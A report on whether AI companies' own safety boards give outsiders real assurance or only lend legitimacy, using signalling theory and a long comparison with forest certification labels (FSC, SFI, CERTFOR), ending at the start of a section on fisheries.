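# Company-created AI safety boards: when they give real assurance and when they only lend legitimacy

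## What a safety board can tell an outsider

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence have set up bodies to oversee the safety of what they build. Their names vary (council, committee, panel, trust), and so do their powers. Some meet a few times a year and offer advice the company can ignore, while a few can delay a release. In this report, "safety board" means any body a company creates to advise on, review or decide safety matters. The term does not include the board of directors, which is legally responsible for the whole business, though a safety board may report to the directors or draw its members from them.

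Companies cite their safety boards when they ask customers, governments and the public for trust. At best, a board provides assurance, meaning evidence that gives outsiders good reason to believe that a product or practice meets a stated standard. At worst, it is a means of legitimacy laundering, in which the company gains public trust from the board's existence or its members' reputations while the board changes little. Most real cases probably fall in between, and the two are hard to tell apart on the day a board is announced.

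### The view from outside

A hospital choosing an AI system and a regulator deciding whether to step in both need facts that the developer holds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a safety test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They argue that publishing everything would not fix this, because some details are confidential for good reason (a full account of a safeguard helps people who want to break it) and many take expertise to understand. When developers do let outside testers see private material, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and what gets published. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have some stake in the additional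 auditing they propose. Their diagnosis still looks sound, because people who have tried to grade developers from outside keep having the same problem.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. (Two of them also co-wrote the auditing paper, so the two works are not wholly independent.) The median score was 18%. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies also revise these policies, and unless they log the changes and the reasons for them, readers cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from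 a weakened commitment. The scores measure only what companies wrote down. A developer may have a strict internal committee that it never describes, but outsiders cannot give it credit for that.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers, also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute works from public documents and a company survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a panel of specialists cannot find out who can stop a release, a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to do so.

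So outsiders end up accepting the existence of a safety board in place of evidence, and companies encourage this. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 documents on safety and related themes from the websites of three leading developers, Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). They found that the companies build authority partly by presenting boards, committees and named experts, and that they do not make clear who would be accountable for actual harm. Their reading of this corporate prose is interpretive and deliberately critical, and it cannot show that the committees are idle. It does suggest why outsiders so often first encounter a safety board as a list of distinguished names.

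### Signals that cost something

Economists have a standard account of when an outsider should take such a display seriously. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, applicants are worth either 1 or 2 to the employer. Education takes effort and money but does not raise productivity, and y units of it cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2.

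Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of schooling, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs a less productive applicant y\* and a more productive one y\*/2. The less productive applicant will skip the schooling if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* is above 1. The more productive applicant will get it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* is below 2. Between those limits, only the more productive applicant gets the schooling, which confirms the employer's belief that schooling identifies better workers. If y\* is 0.5, the less productive applicant nets 1.5 with schooling and 1 without it, so everybody gets the schooling and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence's general condition is that a signal cannot distinguish applicants unless it costs the better applicant less.

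A panel of famous members with no powers doesn't help an outsider judge whether a company is careful, because the fees and meeting rooms cost careful and careless companies about the same. An approval right, which prevents the company from releasing a product until the board agrees, is better evidence because it restricts a careless company more. A company that would have held back a dangerous product anyway faces only some delay and paperwork, while one that intends to release it regardless may be unable to.

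Spence's model fits AI developers only loosely. It assumes that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a handful of AI companies face the same audience year after year, and outsiders who catch one faking may trust it less later. That should make the companies' signals somewhat more honest than the model predicts. But Spence's employer eventually finds out how good each worker is and adjusts, while someone who relies on a safety board may wait a very long time for such a correction, because outsiders tend not to hear about near misses inside a company. Meanwhile, Brundage and colleagues warn, adverse selection can favor less cautious developers, who make similar safety claims at lower cost than responsible ones.

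### An example with invented numbers

The same idea is often easier to apply in terms of probability. A board constrains its company if it stops or changes at least some releases that the company would otherwise have made. An outsider can then ask how much more likely an observation is if the board constrains the company than if it does not. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose an outsider starts with a probability of 0.30 that a board constrains its company, then observes something that has probability *a* if the board does constrain the company and *b* if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's new probability is 0.30*a* / (0.30*a* + 0.70*b*).

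| Observation | Chance if the board constrains (*a*) | Chance if it does not (*b*) | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces eminent members | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33 |
| The board publishes a refusal that delayed a product | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.104 ≈ 0.87 |
| No such refusal appears | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.896 ≈ 0.23 |

Eminent members barely change the outsider's estimate, because almost any company that wants them can get them. Even five signs this weak, if fully independent, would raise it only from 0.30 to about 0.44, and in practice they would not be independent, since a company that can recruit one well-known professor can usually recruit several.

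A published refusal is a separating signal, an observable feature that is much more common among boards that constrain their companies than among boards that do not. Here the ratio is fifteen to one. But an outsider with these beliefs should expect to see a refusal only about one time in ten. Silence is ambiguous because the board may have had nothing to refuse, it may have refused in private, or the company may have dropped a product because it knew what the board would say. The estimated probability that the board constrains its company therefore falls only modestly, to 0.23. A longer silence should count for more. If the figures describe one year, three years without a published refusal, again treated as independent, lower the estimate to about 0.14.

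Companies can also learn what outsiders look for. If careless companies began to stage small refusals, raising their chance of a refusal from 0.02 to 0.15, an outsider who saw a refusal would put the probability that the company is careful at only 0.46. This is one reason it matters whether a refusal delayed something the company wanted to sell.

### Structure for show

Fraud can explain a committee that changes nothing, but sociologists have a less sinister explanation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt offices, programmes and professional titles because society expects them to, and that doing so helps them survive whether or not the new structure helps with the work. When the structure gets in the way of the work, as it often does, organisations "decouple" the two, keeping the structure for show while making daily decisions without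 it.

Some of the symptoms Meyer and Rowan list would be recognisable in a safety board. Goals become vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), data on results disappear, and inspection becomes ceremony. They also note that a university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige and perhaps research grants but gets less teaching for its money. An eminent name on a safety panel could work the same way. The paper illustrates its theory but does not test it, so it gives no idea how common decoupling is. Its most useful point for an outsider may be that the people involved are frequently sincere. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that holds such arrangements together "in no way fraudulent". A decoupled safety board can consist of honest experts whose careful work has no effect on release decisions, so asking whether they are sincere will not reveal the problem.

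*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. The first, between symbol and substance, occurs when a company holds a certificate but does not do what the certificate attests. The second, between means and ends, occurs when a company meets every criterion but the criteria do not achieve what their designers wanted. A safety board could follow its charter faithfully and still fail in the second way, for example if the charter covered offensive language but the real danger was cyberattacks.

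"Ethics washing" is the charge that a company has decoupled on purpose. In 2019, after Google created and quickly dissolved an outside AI council, the AI researcher Ben Wagner explained the term to the Press Herald as companies "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". In the same report, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called such efforts on the whole "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", though still unproven in practice. Joanna Bryson, who had agreed to serve on the council, doubted that Google wanted it merely for display. Both sides were guessing at motives. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its military work, complained that companies were creating oversight bodies with no authority to restrain them, which an outsider can check.

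"Safety washing" applies the same accusation to safety. The essay *Beware safety-washing* models the term on greenwashing, in which companies mislead people into thinking their products or practices are good for the environment, and warns readers not to assume that certain AI groups take safety seriously enough. This is the meaning that concerns safety boards, but the phrase has since gained another. The paper *Safety Washing* (2026) uses it to describe how standard tests overestimate the safety of language models, which can happen without any company intending to deceive.

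### Writing, checking and deciding

People often conflate three jobs when they argue about safety boards: writing the standard for what counts as safe enough, checking a product or company against that standard, and deciding whether to release the product.

With product labels, one organisation usually writes the standard and another, an auditing firm called the certifier, visits the business to check compliance. (Cihon and colleagues call the checking party the assessor and use "certifier" for whoever grants the certificate.) The producer mostly decides what to do about the result, and can sell the goods without the label if the audit goes badly. AI developers tend to write their own safety policies, invite outsiders to check some part of them, and leave that decision to their own executives or directors.

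Respected outsiders who test a model may have no say in whether it is released, though people often take their involvement as approval. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. A tester can do both well and report that a model gives real help to a would-be hacker, and the company can still release it. When one party verifies, evaluates and decides on release, it is doing what Cihon and colleagues call self-certification. They note that this creates a conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can sometimes offset.

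### Eight features to look for

An outsider can learn at least something about each of the following features from charters, contracts, announcements and a board's own publications. Each feature could plausibly distinguish boards that give real assurance from those that only lend legitimacy, but testing this requires comparing how boards with and without it have behaved.

1. Power over release. The body may be able to block a product, or to delay it, or only to comment. An approval right is the strong form. Many powers sit lower down because executives can overrule them: the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

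2. Who appoints the members, who can remove them, and who can dissolve the body. People tend to ask about the first and forget the last. A veto is worth little if the company can abolish the board that holds it.

3. Who pays, and whether pay depends on the verdict. Nearly all of these bodies live on the company's money one way or another, so the source of the money may reveal less than the terms. An endowment that the company hands over in advance leaves members freer than a contract that comes up for renewal just after a harsh finding. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one.

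4. Access and staff. Members who see only the slides that the product team prepared will find what the product team chose to show. Cihon and colleagues advise that assessors gather their own evidence and not rely on documents from the applicant, which takes staff and time as well as permission.

5. The right to publish without the company's consent. In the worked example the outsider could learn from silence only because a refusal had some chance of becoming public. If the company controls publication, silence means next to nothing.

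6. A record of adverse decisions, meaning findings or rulings that go against the interest of the company that created or pays the body. This is the only feature on the list that a lawyer cannot draft in an afternoon.

7. Sanctions and an outside backstop. Something should happen when the company ignores the board, and preferably somebody beyond the company's control should be able to make it happen: a court, a regulator, or a large customer who walks away.

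8. Rules fixed in advance. A threshold that the company wrote down before it had a product to sell is harder to bend than a judgement it makes in launch week. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk also makes any later weakening visible. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25% on setting one.

These features depend on one another. A board with approval rights can't properly judge what it is approving without access to the relevant information, and outsiders can't see a record of adverse decisions unless somebody can publish it. The features can also conflict, since the people with the best access are often employees, whom the company can dismiss. By Spence's reasoning, the features that most burden a careless company (a real veto, freedom to publish, and a board the company can't dissolve) should best distinguish careful companies from careless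 ones. That is a guess from theory, and older industries offer some chance to test it.

### Why product labels, and what can mislead in their record

A customer cannot tell from using a chatbot how thoroughly the developer tested it. Cihon and colleagues call such qualities Potemkin attributes, meaning that outsiders cannot detect them at all without inside information. Outsiders can detect credence attributes, such as whether a system is biased, but only as a pattern over many observations or at great cost. Labels for timber, fish and coffee also address hidden qualities, such as how a logger treated the forest, which a shopper cannot tell from a plank. These labels have been doing so for longer than any AI safety board.

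They also allow a test of the common suspicion that a body founded by industry must be weak, which is reasonable but unproven. In forestry and some other trades, an industry-founded label, started by the certified firms or their trade association, has competed with an independent label, whose rules other parties control, whoever first funded it. A Responsible AI Institute summary of a 2022 article by Graeme Auld, Ashley Casovan, Amanda Clarke and Benjamin Faveri describes three ways in which companies and civil-society groups use private schemes in dealing with governments: to fend off state rules, to push governments to adopt particular rules, or to set an example for governments to follow. If companies use such schemes for all three purposes, knowing who founded a scheme is not enough to tell which purpose it serves.

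The record of labels can mislead because of the selection effect, the error of crediting a label with good conduct that its members would have shown anyway. In another invented case, 40 of 100 firms run clean operations. When a label is introduced, 30 of the clean firms and 5 of the others join. Although the label has changed no firm's behaviour, 86% of members are clean, compared with 15% of non-members.

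Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies are more likely to have environmental practices in place and that companies with those practices perform better. They take this as a sign that well-designed certification can change what companies do. They may be right, but the same correlations would appear if well-run companies were simply the ones that applied. They also note that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt standards more thoroughly because they can afford to.

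How much this matters depends on what the outsider wants to know. In Spence's example, education does not improve workers, but it still helps an employer tell who is worth hiring. Similarly, a buyer who only wants to find a careful supplier can use a label that changes nothing about how suppliers behave, as long as careful suppliers are the ones who join the scheme. Someone who counts on a safety board to stop a bad release needs more, because the board has to change the company's decision when the company would otherwise go ahead. Researchers can isolate such an effect by comparing firms before and after they join with similar firms that stayed out, or by studying a rule change that the firms did not choose. There are only a handful of AI developers, each with a different board, so both methods have little data to use. A documented decision that went against the company's plans is therefore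 unusually useful evidence, because it lets an outsider compare what the company was about to do with what it did.

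## Forests: the Forest Stewardship Council and the industry's own labels

Since the mid-1990s, an independent label and several labels founded by the industry have competed to certify wood, often in the same country and sometimes on the same property. Satellite images show whether an owner kept the forest standing.

In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a convention to protect forests. A year later a coalition of campaign groups, including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund, started the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an independent label that came before the industry's own. Its founders offered certification as an alternative to boycotts, according to *'Glocalizing' land-use and forest governance in the tropics*. An owner who managed a forest to the FSC's standard could sell the wood under its label, and customers who cared might pay more for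 it or at least keep buying. Meidinger (2002), in *Forest Certification as a Global Civil Society Regulatory Institution*, describes forest certification as cross-border networks of very different actors who set and enforce standards for forests around the world, which people usually expect governments to do.

### Three chambers

The FSC's founders designed its voting rules to prevent any one interest from capturing the standard. Every member, whether an organisation or an individual, belongs to one of three chambers: environmental, which includes conservation groups; social, which includes trade unions, Indigenous peoples' organisations and community groups; and economic, which includes timber companies, retailers and other businesses. Each chamber has a third of the total vote, however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from richer countries ("North") and poorer ones ("South")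 have half the votes each, so northern businesses, for example, control one-sixth of the total.

If the FSC had, for example, 500 business members and 100 social groups, a social group's vote would count on average five times as much as a business's. If another 500 timber companies joined, the business chamber would still have a third of the vote. Businesses can't pass a motion alone, but they do have a real say. The FSC at first limited economic interests to a quarter of the vote, then moved to equal thirds in 1996. A label can include the industry it certifies and still be independent, as long as the industry doesn't control it.

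The members' ten principles cover matters such as obeying the law, workers' and Indigenous people's rights, and forests of high conservation value. National and regional groups turn these into detailed local standards. The FSC leaves certification to accredited certifiers. According to Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, a certifier audits the forest, grants a five-year certificate and inspects every year. If it finds a shortfall, it issues a corrective action request, which lists what the owner must change to get or keep the certificate. An owner who fails to make the changes promptly can lose the certificate.

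### The trade association's answer

The American Forest and Paper Association, which represents American timber and paper companies, started the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, describe it as an alternative to the FSC that gave the association's members more flexibility. At first, the SFI was a code of conduct that the association wrote and its own members had to follow.

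According to *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S*, control of SFI later passed to an independent board, and in 2002 SFI added outside certification and a product label. In 2005 it won endorsement from the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella body that European forest owners' associations had founded in 1999. PEFC recognises national schemes that meet its requirements rather than imposing one worldwide standard, and its endorsement gave SFI standing abroad. In 2007, thirteen years after the trade association created it, SFI separated from the association completely.

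Critics were unimpressed, at least in the middle of this process. In May 2005, with the outside audits already in place, a group of campaign organisations took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that compared SFI to "the fox guarding the henhouse" and called it greenwashing. But by 2011 the Congressional Research Service (2011), which advises the US Congress, could describe the two programmes as very similar in many regards. Both brought environmental, social and economic interests together to negotiate their standards, both used accredited outside certifiers, and both had requirements for public transparency. (Under both, the forest owner also pays the certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient.)

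By 2011, an outsider with a checklist of governance features would therefore have had trouble telling the two apart. The industry labels also covered more forest. Fischer and Lyon cite figures from about that time of 143 million hectares under the FSC and 232 million under PEFC, the umbrella scheme that includes SFI.

### What the two rulebooks require

Similar governance could have produced similar rules, but researchers who compared the schemes disagreed about whether competition was lowering standards, raising them or making them more alike. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced much of the disagreement to the word "stringent", which people were using for three different things: scope (whether a standard addresses an issue at all), prescriptiveness (how little choice the rule leaves to the company) and performance level (for example,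 the largest area a company may clear-cut or how close to a stream it may log). A standard that only requires companies to have a policy on clear-cutting addresses the issue without limiting how much they may cut.

They compared the FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. They classed a requirement as flexible if it left the company discretion, somewhat prescriptive if it was binding but concerned procedure (having a plan or a management system), and most prescriptive if it was binding and substantive (meeting a threshold in the forest).

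Some of the differences are large:

| Issue | FSC (US standard) | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning forest into something else | Forbidden, except in limited areas with clear long-term conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped as conservation forest | Support conservation programmes; no duty to identify or restore old growth |
| Threatened species | Survey for them or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |
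| Public reporting and consultation | On public and private land | On public land |

The small change of wording in the row on threatened species matters. If a rule covers only known sites, a company that never looks for a rare owl has no sites it must protect.

Most of the changes came in 2010, when both programmes revised their rules. Neither programme changed its rules on 21 of the 48 issues. On another 21, the gap in prescriptiveness widened, usually because the more demanding programme added requirements and the other did not. The FSC alone added requirements on 16 issues, almost all of them ecological. It also dropped some requirements on community benefits and land tenure, which brought it closer to SFI. In 2015 SFI moved closer to the FSC on plantations, chemicals and logging on tribal land, while the rules on the other 45 issues did not change.

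So the industry label did not start a race to the bottom. But it was strictest about making full use of each felled tree, training workers, supporting research, educating the public, and managing how a harvest looks from the road. Judge-Lord and colleagues note that firms might do many of these things anyway, or would gain from them collectively through a better reputation. By Spence's reasoning about signals, a buyer learns little from rules like these, because a careless company can follow them at almost the same cost as a careful one.

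The sociologist Christine Overdevest had reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2010, arguing that competition with the FSC and campaigners' public comparisons had pushed the industry's schemes to raise their standards. Both findings can be right, because an industry label can improve a great deal and still trail a rival that is improving too. Between 1994 and 2007 SFI went from a members' code to a standard with outside audits, a big change that came largely before the period that Judge-Lord and colleagues coded. The findings also depend on which documents are compared. When Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the two international rulebooks, they found that PEFC had added requirements slightly faster than the FSC from 2008 to 2015 and had come to cover a similar range of issues, although the FSC's rulebook remained more prescriptive, especially on ecology.

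The pattern probably extends beyond wood. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*, an analysis of 51 agricultural labels, also found that industry-sponsored labels had less stringent requirements and provided fewer public benefits. However, all of this evidence concerns written requirements, which offer protection only if producers follow them.

### A model of two labels

Adding a second label could leave forests worse off even if every company obeyed its label's rules. Fischer and Lyon show how this could happen, using a model in which a campaigning NGO runs one label and a trade association runs the other.

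Each firm can improve its environmental practice by an amount *s*, at a cost of θ*s*, where θ is low for firms that find improvement easy. Customers can't see *s* for themselves but trust the labels. They pay *p*(*s*) for a product whose label guarantees *s*, and *p*(0) for an unlabelled one. With a single label on the market, a firm joins if

*p*(*s*) − θ*s* > *p*(0),

or in other words if its θ is below (*p*(*s*) − *p*(0))/*s*. A stricter standard lowers that cutoff, so fewer firms join. The NGO chooses the standard that gives the greatest total improvement, which is the standard multiplied by the share of firms that adopt it. The trade association chooses the one that gives firms the greatest total profit. Fischer and Lyon prove that, for most of the familiar ways in which costs might be distributed, an NGO on its own sets a stricter standard than a trade association on its own.

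In their worked example, *p*(*s*) = ln(1 + *s*) and θ is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. The last column below is the sum of each standard multiplied by its share of firms.

| Labels available | NGO standard (share of firms) | Industry standard (share of firms) | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.00 (15.6%) | none | 1.40 |
| Industry only | none | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.00 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

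When the industry label enters, the NGO keeps its standard and loses nearly half its members. For example, a firm with θ = 0.2 earns 2.30 − 1.80 = 0.50 under the NGO label, which beats having no label, but it earns 0.93 − 0.31 = 0.62 under the industry label. It switches, and its improvement falls from 9 to 1.53. A firm with θ = 0.5 would lose money under the NGO label, so it did nothing before. It now joins the industry label, and its improvement rises from 0 to 1.53. About 7% of firms behave like the first and 35% like the second. The total loss and gain in improvement cancel exactly, but this depends on costs being evenly spread across firms.

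The industry label is also weaker when it competes with the NGO label (1.53) than it would be alone (2.16). The firms that can improve most cheaply choose the NGO label, and they are the ones that would have profited from a stricter industry standard. The trade association then sets its standard to suit the remaining members, whose costs are higher.

With other distributions of costs, adding an industry label to the NGO's can help or harm the environment. In all of Fischer and Lyon's simulations, the industry loosened its standard and the NGO label lost market share, but the NGO sometimes tightened its standard and sometimes relaxed it. Whenever the NGO relaxed its standard, the environment did worse than with the NGO label alone. In one case, the NGO's share of firms fell from 80% to 20%. Two labels tend to help when they attract different kinds of firm and to hurt when they compete for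 the same ones. In the model, adding its own label alongside the NGO's never lowers the industry's profits.

The widening gap of 2010 closely resembles Fischer and Lyon's model, with each label moving towards its own customers. The longer history fits less well, since SFI became more demanding while the FSC was competing with it. The test is inexact, because the model compares an industry label facing a rival with one that has the market to itself, which SFI never had. The mismatch is most likely due to something Fischer and Lyon say they left out. In their model, the NGO can't campaign against the other label, and customers already know exactly what each label guarantees. Real campaigners bought newspaper advertisements to tell customers that one of the labels was worth less than it seemed. The model leaves out the reason such campaigns give a trade association to tighten its standard.

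### Three schemes in Chile

The most useful test of what labels do in practice comes from Chile, where an independent label, an industry-founded one and a negotiated moratorium took hold at nearly the same time. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) compared the three in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*.

By the end of the twentieth century, deforestation in Chile was mainly due to landowners replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. A law to protect native forest spent 15 years in parliament before it passed in 2007. Meanwhile, American retailers had begun asking for sustainable wood, and the main forestry trade association worked with several semi-official agencies to create a national label, CERTFOR, which PEFC later endorsed. Environmental groups had no part in writing its standard. The two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, sought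 CERTFOR certificates for most of their subsidiaries, while some other companies sought FSC certification. Nearly all the companies that the FSC certified in its first five years in Chile had helped to draft its Chilean standard.

The moratorium grew out of a conflict. In 2002 the campaign group ForestEthics ran an advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean wood. Home Depot, a large American retailer of building materials, then helped bring the sides together. In 2003 Arauco and CMPC signed the Joint Solutions Project, an agreement with Home Depot and ten environmental groups in which the two companies promised not to clear natural forest on their land. A third company signed a similar agreement in 2007, and by then the participants owned 64% of Chile's plantations.

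The three schemes made roughly the same promise, so if their results were very different, the wording of the central rule is unlikely to be the main reason. Each banned further conversion of natural forest to plantations and called for monitoring by third parties. The differences were smaller. The FSC also restricted certificates for plantations that had already replaced natural forest, with a 1994 cutoff, and the moratorium barred companies from encouraging other landowners to clear.

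Heilmayr and Lambin combined property records with land-use maps to calculate how fast plantations replaced natural forest on each forestry company's property from 1986 to 2001 and from 2001 to 2011. They dealt with the selection effect in two steps. First, they matched participating properties with non-participating ones that had looked about equally likely to join, based on features such as land quality, location and the potential profit from plantations. Then they compared changes over time. If conversion fell from 3% to 2% a year on participating properties and from 3% to 2.5% on their matches (invented figures), they would credit the scheme with a reduction of half a percentage point. Comparing changes removes the effect of any constant difference between owners, including a long-standing preference for leaving forest alone.

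| Scheme | Estimated change in the yearly conversion rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any of the three | −0.338 ± 0.294 |
| Moratorium only | −0.508 ± 0.304 |
| FSC only | −0.870 ± 0.373 |
| CERTFOR only | No statistically significant reduction |

In direct comparisons, the FSC did better than both the moratorium and CERTFOR, and the moratorium did better than CERTFOR. The FSC's advantage over CERTFOR is the more robust result, because its advantage over the moratorium shrank when Heilmayr and Lambin accounted for neighbouring properties influencing each other. They found no sign that clearing had simply moved to land near the participating properties. Joining several schemes brought no clear extra benefit, and in some versions of the analysis, properties in both the FSC and the moratorium did worse than those in the FSC alone.

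On this evidence the industry-founded label was the weakest of the three, but only a small number of companies made the decisions, so the hundreds of properties may amount to few independent cases. When Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for properties with the same owner behaving alike, the combined result for all three schemes was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17), although the separate results for the FSC and the moratorium held up. The method also can't rule out that some companies joined the FSC because they had already decided to stop clearing. FSC properties did have lower rates of past conversion, while campaigners had aimed the moratorium at companies with high rates.

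The total effect was also modest. All three schemes promised to end conversion, but together they cut its yearly rate by between 2% and 23%. Heilmayr and Lambin estimate that this saved 3,820 hectares of forest, while owners converted 124,000 hectares of natural forest on the properties in the study to plantations over the full 25 years. The true effect after signing was probably larger, because the "after" period starts in 2001, two years before the moratorium existed.

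Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that schemes work better when industry and environmental groups collaborate on them, though they acknowledge that three schemes are too few to prove it. Companies took a full part in drafting the scheme that worked best, which fits this suggestion and is awkward for anyone who thinks industry involvement is itself the problem. CERTFOR differed from the other two by excluding everyone except industry. The moratorium, which came second, had no chambers or label, but it had named companies, a single simple promise, and a large customer at the table whom campaigners could embarrass.

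### No visible effect in Mexico

If the FSC's governance were enough to produce results, it should have done so elsewhere. Blackman and colleagues looked for the same kind of effect in Mexico, which at the time had the third-highest number of FSC certificates in the developing world. Communities own most of the country's forest, including many of the certified forests.

Their 2015 working paper covers 3,010 forest properties from 2001 to 2012, of which 64 held an FSC certificate at some point. They used satellite data to measure how much of each property had been cleared each year, whether by its managers or by anyone else. Like Heilmayr and Lambin, they matched each certified property with up to four similar uncertified ones in the same part of the country. They then controlled for permanent differences between properties and for events that affected all of them in a given year. In another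 version, they used only the 64 certified properties and compared the years with a certificate to the years without.

They found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation, whether in the years just before certification, in any year after it, in the north or south separately, or among forests that used selective logging. In the main models, certification was associated with 18% to 33% more clearing, though chance could easily account for that. The journal version of *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) reached the same conclusion.

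This is weaker evidence against the FSC than it first appears. The average property lost only about 0.11% of its area a year, so certification had little clearing to prevent. In the matched comparison, the estimate and its standard error both round to 0.03 percentage points, giving a 95% interval from roughly a quarter less clearing to four-fifths more. That interval includes a reduction as large as the combined one in Chile. The comparison forests also had government logging permits, so certification had to improve on some existing regulation. Satellite images of clearing can also miss forests that are thinning and losing species.

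Still, there are signs that many Mexican certificates changed little. Early promoters of the FSC there concentrated on forests that were already well managed. Blackman and two other colleagues had earlier read more than 1,000 corrective action requests that certifiers sent to 35 Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedural matters or with social, economic and legal issues, and asked for little change in the forest itself. In the yearly estimates, clearing appeared to jump in the fourth year of a certificate and drop in the fifth, just before the renewal audit. Managers may have been clearing before the auditors came back, but the pattern is not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

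Studies from other countries have mixed results. Blackman and colleagues found only six earlier studies that tried to account for the selection effect quantitatively. One, on Indonesian Borneo, found that the FSC reduced deforestation but increased the number of small gaps in the forest. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no effect on deforestation. One in the Brazilian Amazon found minor effects on a range of outcomes, which the researchers attributed to the best-run forests being the ones that sought certificates. In Honduras, loggers used gentler methods on certified plots, but fewer young trees grew back there. The Swedish study is the most relevant to the competition between labels because it covered both the FSC and PEFC. It found that neither reduced breaches of the rules that protect valuable habitats.

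Studies with less rigorous methods report more favorable results. A review of corrective action requests from 129 randomly chosen FSC forests in 21 countries found that most of the requests called for real changes on the ground. In the United States and Canada, managers of forests certified by the FSC and by SFI told researchers that certification had led them to make substantial changes. These managers may well be right, but they also have the most reason to think the effort was worth it.

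Differences in who joined probably explain much of the contrast between Chile and Mexico. The Chilean participants were large exporters that could still profit from converting a lot of natural forest. Before the schemes, their net loss of natural forest was 1.83% a year, more than double the average for central Chile. Their American customers were also paying attention. In Mexico, most of the forests that joined were not the ones under threat. To reduce clearing, a label has to get some reluctant owners to join, by attracting or pressuring them.

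### What the rivalry changed

Competition from the FSC changed the industry's labels. Early outside assessments of CERTFOR found weak protection for natural forest, but the final standard explicitly limited its conversion, and Heilmayr and Lambin think the FSC's presence may have been one reason. Arauco and CMPC had backed CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC. When environmental groups kept criticising it, both companies sought FSC certificates as well. By the time *Pine plantations and five decades of land use change in central Chile* was published, most of Chile's large timber companies had formally protected the native forest left on their land as part of certification, though small and medium-sized owners who sell within Chile face much less pressure to do so.

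SFI changed in a similar way, but less completely. In response to critics, it added an independent board and outside audits, and finally separated fully from the trade association. Its founders gave up a great deal of formal control, and they probably would not have done so without a stricter rival and campaigners who kept pointing to it. SFI's forestry rules changed less than its governance. Three years after the separation, it relaxed its rules on old growth while the FSC tightened its own. The plainer explanation is that an industry label can change who governs it more easily than which trees its members may cut, though a critic might call this decoupling. Governments have also applied pressure, and both the FSC and PEFC revised their standards after importing countries passed laws against illegally logged timber.

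Campaigners continued to criticize the industry's labels. *On The Ground 2011* (2011), a dossier of complaints against PEFC and SFI, lists more than a dozen cases, from woodland habitats in Sweden to CERTFOR in Chile, under headings such as legal compliance, poor consultation and the conduct of audits. Supporters of the FSC wrote it to make a case against the industry's labels, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for judging how common they were.

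The FSC has had serious failures of its own. Greenpeace International, which had helped found it, gave up its membership in 2018 because it no longer thought the label reliably protected forests. In 2017 the FSC cut ties with Schweighofer, an Austrian timber company that held FSC certificates, over illegally logged wood from Romania. It had first chosen to put the company on probation. Cutting ties was a real decision against the company, but the case reached the FSC through undercover work and complaints by environmental groups, and the company had kept its certificates in the meantime despite routine audits.

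## Fisheries: a label founded by Unilever and WWF

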